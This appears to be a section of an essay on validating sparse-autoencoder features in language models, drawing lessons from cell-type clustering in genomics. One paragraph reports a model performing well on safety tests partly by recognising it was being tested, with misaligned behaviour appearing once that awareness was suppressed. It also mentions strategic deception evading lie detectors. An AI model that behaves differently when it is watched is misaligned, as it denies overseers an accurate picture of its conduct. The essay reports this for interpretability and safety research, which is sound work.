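Neuronpedia identifies each latent by its model, its SAE and its number. This identifier is precise but applies only to one training run. If researchers train the SAE again, the numbers no longer correspond, and nothing like Miller and colleagues' common names connects the old entries to the new ones. A shared dictionary could help, since its numbers and descriptions stay the same when researchers add a new model. It would still need a way to record synonyms, because Ognev and colleagues found two separate latents for the word "United".

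The sample entry names the model that wrote its label but doesn't indicate how far to trust the label. Biology is also inconsistent about this, although the lung atlas gives an uncertainty score to each label that software copies from the core. A simple scale for latents could have three grades: labels that nobody has checked, labels that predict the latent's activity on new passages, and labels that also predict the effect of an intervention. A further grade could record whether the latent has a counterpart in another SAE or another model.

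Feature catalogues also need a way to retire entries. Yao and colleagues removed clusters of debris before publishing their atlas, and the Cell Ontology marks discarded terms as obsolete. Latent 28,666 still has its label about cell types but no recorded activations. A researcher searching the site for biological features could count it as one.

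## Does the precedent carry over to neural networks?

Whether researchers who study neural networks should adopt these and other practices from genomics depends on an argument by analogy with four premises:

1. Choices that the data do not settle, such as the resolution, change which cell categories an analysis finds.
2. The same is true of the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds.
3. Some practices have separated lasting cell categories from artefacts.
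4. Whatever made those practices work in biology is also present in neural networks.

If all four hold, anyone who claims to have found a feature should put it through the same practices.

Good evidence shows that choices affect results in both fields. One tumour gave between 6 and 27 clusters depending on the settings, and two SAEs that differed only in their seed shared 42% of their latents. But in both fields, common categories are more robust than rare ones. Most of the tumour's cells kept their broad type across settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for latents matched between SAEs for the Pythia 160M model. The rarest latents, active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, compared with 0.96 for the most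 common.

### The record of the checks in biology

Several checks have clearly worked in particular cases. Staining and lineage tracing confirmed the ionocyte, and sorting cells before sequencing exposed glia contaminated with neuronal RNA. These cases don't show how often such checks succeed, and that rate would be hard to calculate because most clusters never get a conclusive test.

Many checks are also not done routinely. Zhou and colleagues surveyed genomics papers and found that only 2.81% tested an interpretation in a wet lab. Nearly half relied on someone looking at the output, and most reported just one to three cases that agreed with known biology. The survey covers predictive models, not clustering studies, so it is only indirect evidence about cell types. But it suggests that easy access to experiments is not enough to make researchers run them.

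The statistical checks also disagree with one another. On one mouse tissue, CHOIR found more than twice as many clusters as the method that uses artificial genes. Biologists had accepted neurons and monocytes as types long before any of these programs existed, so the programs can't be the reason for cell biology's success.

The third premise therefore holds better for some practices than for others. Independent measurement and intervention have the best record. Null models are good at exposing false discoveries in data where the correct answer is known, but using them has not settled how many cell types a tissue contains.

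### What biologists had to start from

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. By the time single-cell sequencing arrived, anatomists had been describing cells for more than a century, so a program that mixed neurons with immune cells was plainly wrong. Nobody has a comparable list of the features in a language model. Researchers know the right answer for a few simple features, such as the first letter of a word or the position of a chess piece, but an SAE that handles these well may still fail on more abstract concepts.

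Biologists also had reasons to expect cell types, because bodies produce the same kinds of cell in every generation and evolution has given many of them separate regulatory programmes. The corresponding idea for networks is universality. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all models converge on the same fundamental units of computation, from a weak one, in which similar tasks, data and architectures lead to similar features. The weak version is more plausible but supports the analogy less. If it is true, we would expect a feature for citations in any model that reads many citations, but it does not imply that the model has a single correct list of features.

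These expectations affect how confident we can be in a candidate that passes a check. The earlier staining example assumed that half of the candidate clusters were real, so a cluster that passed had a 94% chance of being real. Suppose instead that only 5% are real. Of 1,000 candidates, 40 of the 50 real ones would pass, but so would about 48 of the 950 false ones, and a candidate that passed would have only a 46% chance of being real. Nobody knows what share of latents are real in this sense, so an equally accurate check could leave much more doubt about a latent than about a cluster.

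Cells are also natural units. A cell has a membrane, so another laboratory can isolate one with the same markers and examine it, however the clustering program grouped the cells. A token's activation vector is just as definite, but dozens of latents may describe it at once, and only the SAE determines how the vector is divided among them.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks do have natural units, which are their neurons. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and believes researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. He reports that 99% to 100% are when the model has later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and it is contested, as the title of The Information's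 *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* suggests. If he is right, neurons would resemble cells in one useful way, because they stay the same when someone repeats the analysis. Researchers would still have to test the label they give each neuron.

### What researchers can do with a network

A researcher can run the same sentence through a network with and without a latent and keep everything else identical, but a biologist can't sequence the same cell with and without a working *FOXI1* gene, because sequencing destroys the cell. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says interpretability is in a "favorable position" compared with other sciences, because researchers can inspect the whole system, intervene anywhere and build their own null models. Some of these null models require no more than a single pass through the network, whereas the ionocyte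 experiments took years. However, retraining a network from scratch takes little compute only for small models, so tests that need several independently trained networks are rarely practical for the largest ones.

Experiments are easy to run on neural networks, which partly makes up for the lack of anatomy. They can show what a direction does, but they can't provide a list of the features an SAE should have found. The precedent therefore carries over only in part. Practices that compare results with known categories transfer poorly, while those that rely on repetition, null models and intervention transfer well and may work better in networks.

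The second group hardly depends on the analogy, because double dipping produces false discoveries for purely statistical reasons, whether the rows of a table are genes or latents. Genomics adds a record of experienced researchers being misled when they skipped a check, sometimes in ways that reanalysing the same data could not have revealed.

### Four ways a feature claim can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure that need different remedies. The first is estimation error, which covers variation from the seed, sample or settings and failure to correct for testing many latents at once. Retraining, subsampling and statistical correction address it.

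Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Forcing a continuum of cells into separate types is one example, and describing a curved representation with single straight directions may be another. Running more seeds won't help, because every run has the same limitation. The error that remains is the warning sign. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that there is still no guarantee that SAE features are complete, indivisible or faithful to the network's computations. The remedy is to report the remaining error and try another kind of description, such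 as a curve or a gradient.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons* gives a small example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals the input. If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0, the output is still correct, which suggests that it depends on A. Ablating A instead suggests the same about B. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

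A different intervention can rule out two of the explanations. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1. An explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong, and the same test on B rules out the explanation that includes only A. Only the explanation with both nodes remains. When explanations can fit exactly, as here, running more tests on a network can only reduce the number that remain. If no available test separates them, the researcher should report the whole set. For two SAEs that divide a circle differently, this means reporting the plane they share.

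The fourth failure is a mismatch between the measure and the claim. Reading sentiment with a probe, for example, doesn't show that the network computes it. Interpretability scores are also a weak guide to how useful an SAE is for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between the two across 90 SAEs. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable of two SAEs would be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The remedy is to test the claim directly or make a more modest one.

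Comparing a trained network with random ones helps expose the first kind of mismatch. It doesn't solve non-identifiability, because two rival explanations can both fit the trained network better than any explanation fits the random ones.

### Must a useful feature be unique?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues want researchers to treat agreement between training runs as an essential test of an SAE. They measure it as the average absolute cosine between latents matched one to one. Their TopK SAEs reached about 0.80, which they take as evidence against the view that consistency is unattainable. A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

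They support their case with a theorem that, under certain conditions, two dictionaries that reconstruct the same data must be identical except for the order and scale of their latents. The conditions include perfect reconstruction, a fixed limit on the number of active latents and a suitable set of examples. For a toy SAE with 16 latents, three of them active, the theorem's set has 940,800 examples. For a real SAE the number would be astronomically large, and real reconstructions are never perfect, so the theorem does not guarantee the 0.80 agreement. That figure is also something of a best case, because the team chose each design's settings to maximise agreement. They also rank TopK ahead of ReLU designs, the reverse of what Gerasimov and colleagues found.

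The opposing view is that a feature only has to be useful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable and stand in for a larger goal. In one of their examples, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in a set of tests, partly because it was good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Revealing the problem did not require a unique direction. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefer a purpose-built dataset when the target is known.

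*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that success on a proxy task is informative only if it reflects something that holds beyond that task. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Dead Salmons* adds that a test of usefulness without a null model can also produce false discoveries.

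One experiment by Song, Muhamed and colleagues partly supports the pragmatists. An SAE with 160 latents, trained on data made from 80 known features, matched those features with an average cosine of 0.95. Two such SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77, because the spare latents allowed each run to describe the same features differently. Low agreement between runs therefore doesn't mean that a dictionary has missed the true features, and runs can also agree on a wrong answer.

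How much consistency a researcher needs depends on the claim. A team that uses one latent as an alarm in one fixed model may never have to retrain the SAE, though it should test the alarm on unfamiliar cases. Anyone who counts a model's features or reuses a label after retraining needs consistency, because such claims concern more than one dictionary. Circuit explanations need it too, because others will find them hard to check if the latents change from run to run.

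### Methods newer than sparse autoencoders

Researchers were still using SAEs in 2026. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe work at Anthropic on a new variant. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has largely moved away from decomposing whole networks into components and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. If researchers no longer want a complete list of features, the number of features matters less, but they still need to know whether a particular finding is correct.

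In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace latents with sentences. They train two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. This method has no dictionary size to choose, but training explicitly rewards only the reconstruction, not the truth of the description. Different descriptions could produce equally good reconstructions, so non-identifiability is still possible. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, warns that the model that writes the descriptions may also hallucinate thoughts that the network never had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, the kind of practice that has worked best in biology. Training several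 pairs of models from different seeds would test whether the same claims recur in their descriptions.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also use clustering in the J++ lens, which they present as a way to read the concepts in a model's middle layers. An earlier version averaged Jacobians (tables of how small changes in one part of a network affect another) over many positions in the text. The new version clusters the activations at each layer and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then largely discards the clusters that give poor readings and filters out tokens that look spurious. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. But the clustering and the filter both involve choices, and a filter can remove something real, as a quality threshold did when it removed real platelets from a blood sample.

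The argument applies less to probes and steering vectors, because the researcher names the concept in advance and doesn't need an algorithm to determine how many categories exist. Random networks and interventions are still useful for testing what these methods find.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition of a network. It also suggests testing whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient to produce it and specific to one concept. The table below lists practices by the claim that each can support. The last column rates the effort involved, similar to how Zhou and colleagues sort their recommendations. Low effort means that the existing SAE is enough, moderate effort means training more SAEs, and high effort means that the work needs new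 language models or extensive new data.

| Practice | Claim that a good result supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read passages from all levels of activity | The latent responds to this kind of text in the sample | Low |
| Test the label on new passages | The label predicts when the latent is active | Low |
| Compare with a linear probe | The latent is a competitive detector | Low if labelled examples exist |
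| Ablate or steer, with random directions as a control | The direction affects this output | Low |
| Test cases on which rival labels disagree | This label fits better than the rivals tested | Low, but someone has to think of the rivals |
| Retrain the SAE with other seeds and sizes | The category does not depend on one run | Moderate |
| Repeat the analysis on randomized networks | The network learned something beyond what the text provides | Moderate |
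| Repeat the analysis on other text and other models | The finding holds beyond this sample or model | Moderate to high |

In a hypothetical example, an SAE with 16,384 latents is trained on a middle layer of a small language model, and an automated tool labels one latent "sentiment". All the numbers that follow are also invented.

A researcher reads 100 passages from across the latent's range of activity. Of these, 84 contain praise, 3 contain criticism and 13 contain neither. The researcher can write that "in this sample, the latent is active mostly on praise". The word "sentiment" would be too broad, because it also covers criticism.

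The next test uses 1,000 new film reviews, half of them favourable. The latent is active on 410 of the favourable reviews and 60 of the others, so it classifies 850 correctly. The researcher can therefore say that the latent identifies favourable film reviews with 85% accuracy. A linear probe trained on the same activations reaches 93%, so the researcher shouldn't recommend the latent as a detector, though it could still be a genuine discovery.

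In 500 unfinished reviews, ablating the latent lowers the average probability of a favourable next word from 40% to 33%. Ablating random directions of the same size lowers it only to 39%. The researcher can say that the latent's direction "contributes to favourable wording in film reviews", but not that it controls the model's opinion of a film.

Two labels still fit these results. The latent might represent a favourable verdict, or it might respond to words of praise whatever the verdict. To tell them apart, the researcher collects 200 unfavourable reviews with phrases such as "hardly a masterpiece". The latent is active on 170 of them, which supports "words of praise" over "a favourable verdict".

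The researcher then trains ten more SAEs with different seeds. Six contain a close counterpart to the original latent. In the other four, one latent responds to praise for people and another to praise for films, and the original direction lies almost entirely in the plane these two span. The researcher can justifiably say that "SAEs for this layer repeatedly find one or two directions for praise", but "the SAE finds a praise latent" would be too strong.

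For the null model, the researcher randomizes the network 20 times, trains an SAE on each version and picks the latent that best identifies favourable reviews. The test is strict because the original latent was not picked for its accuracy. The best latents from the randomized networks score between 71% and 79%, below the original's 85%, so the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The researcher can write that "the trained network separates favourable reviews better than random networks do", while noting that the reviews' words alone account for much of the accuracy.

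The latent reaches 82% on product reviews but only 56% on political speeches, where guessing would give 50%. The researcher has not tested any other language model. The catalogue entry should therefore name the model and layer, and replace "sentiment" with "words of praise in reviews; sometimes split into two latents; modest effect on favourable wording".
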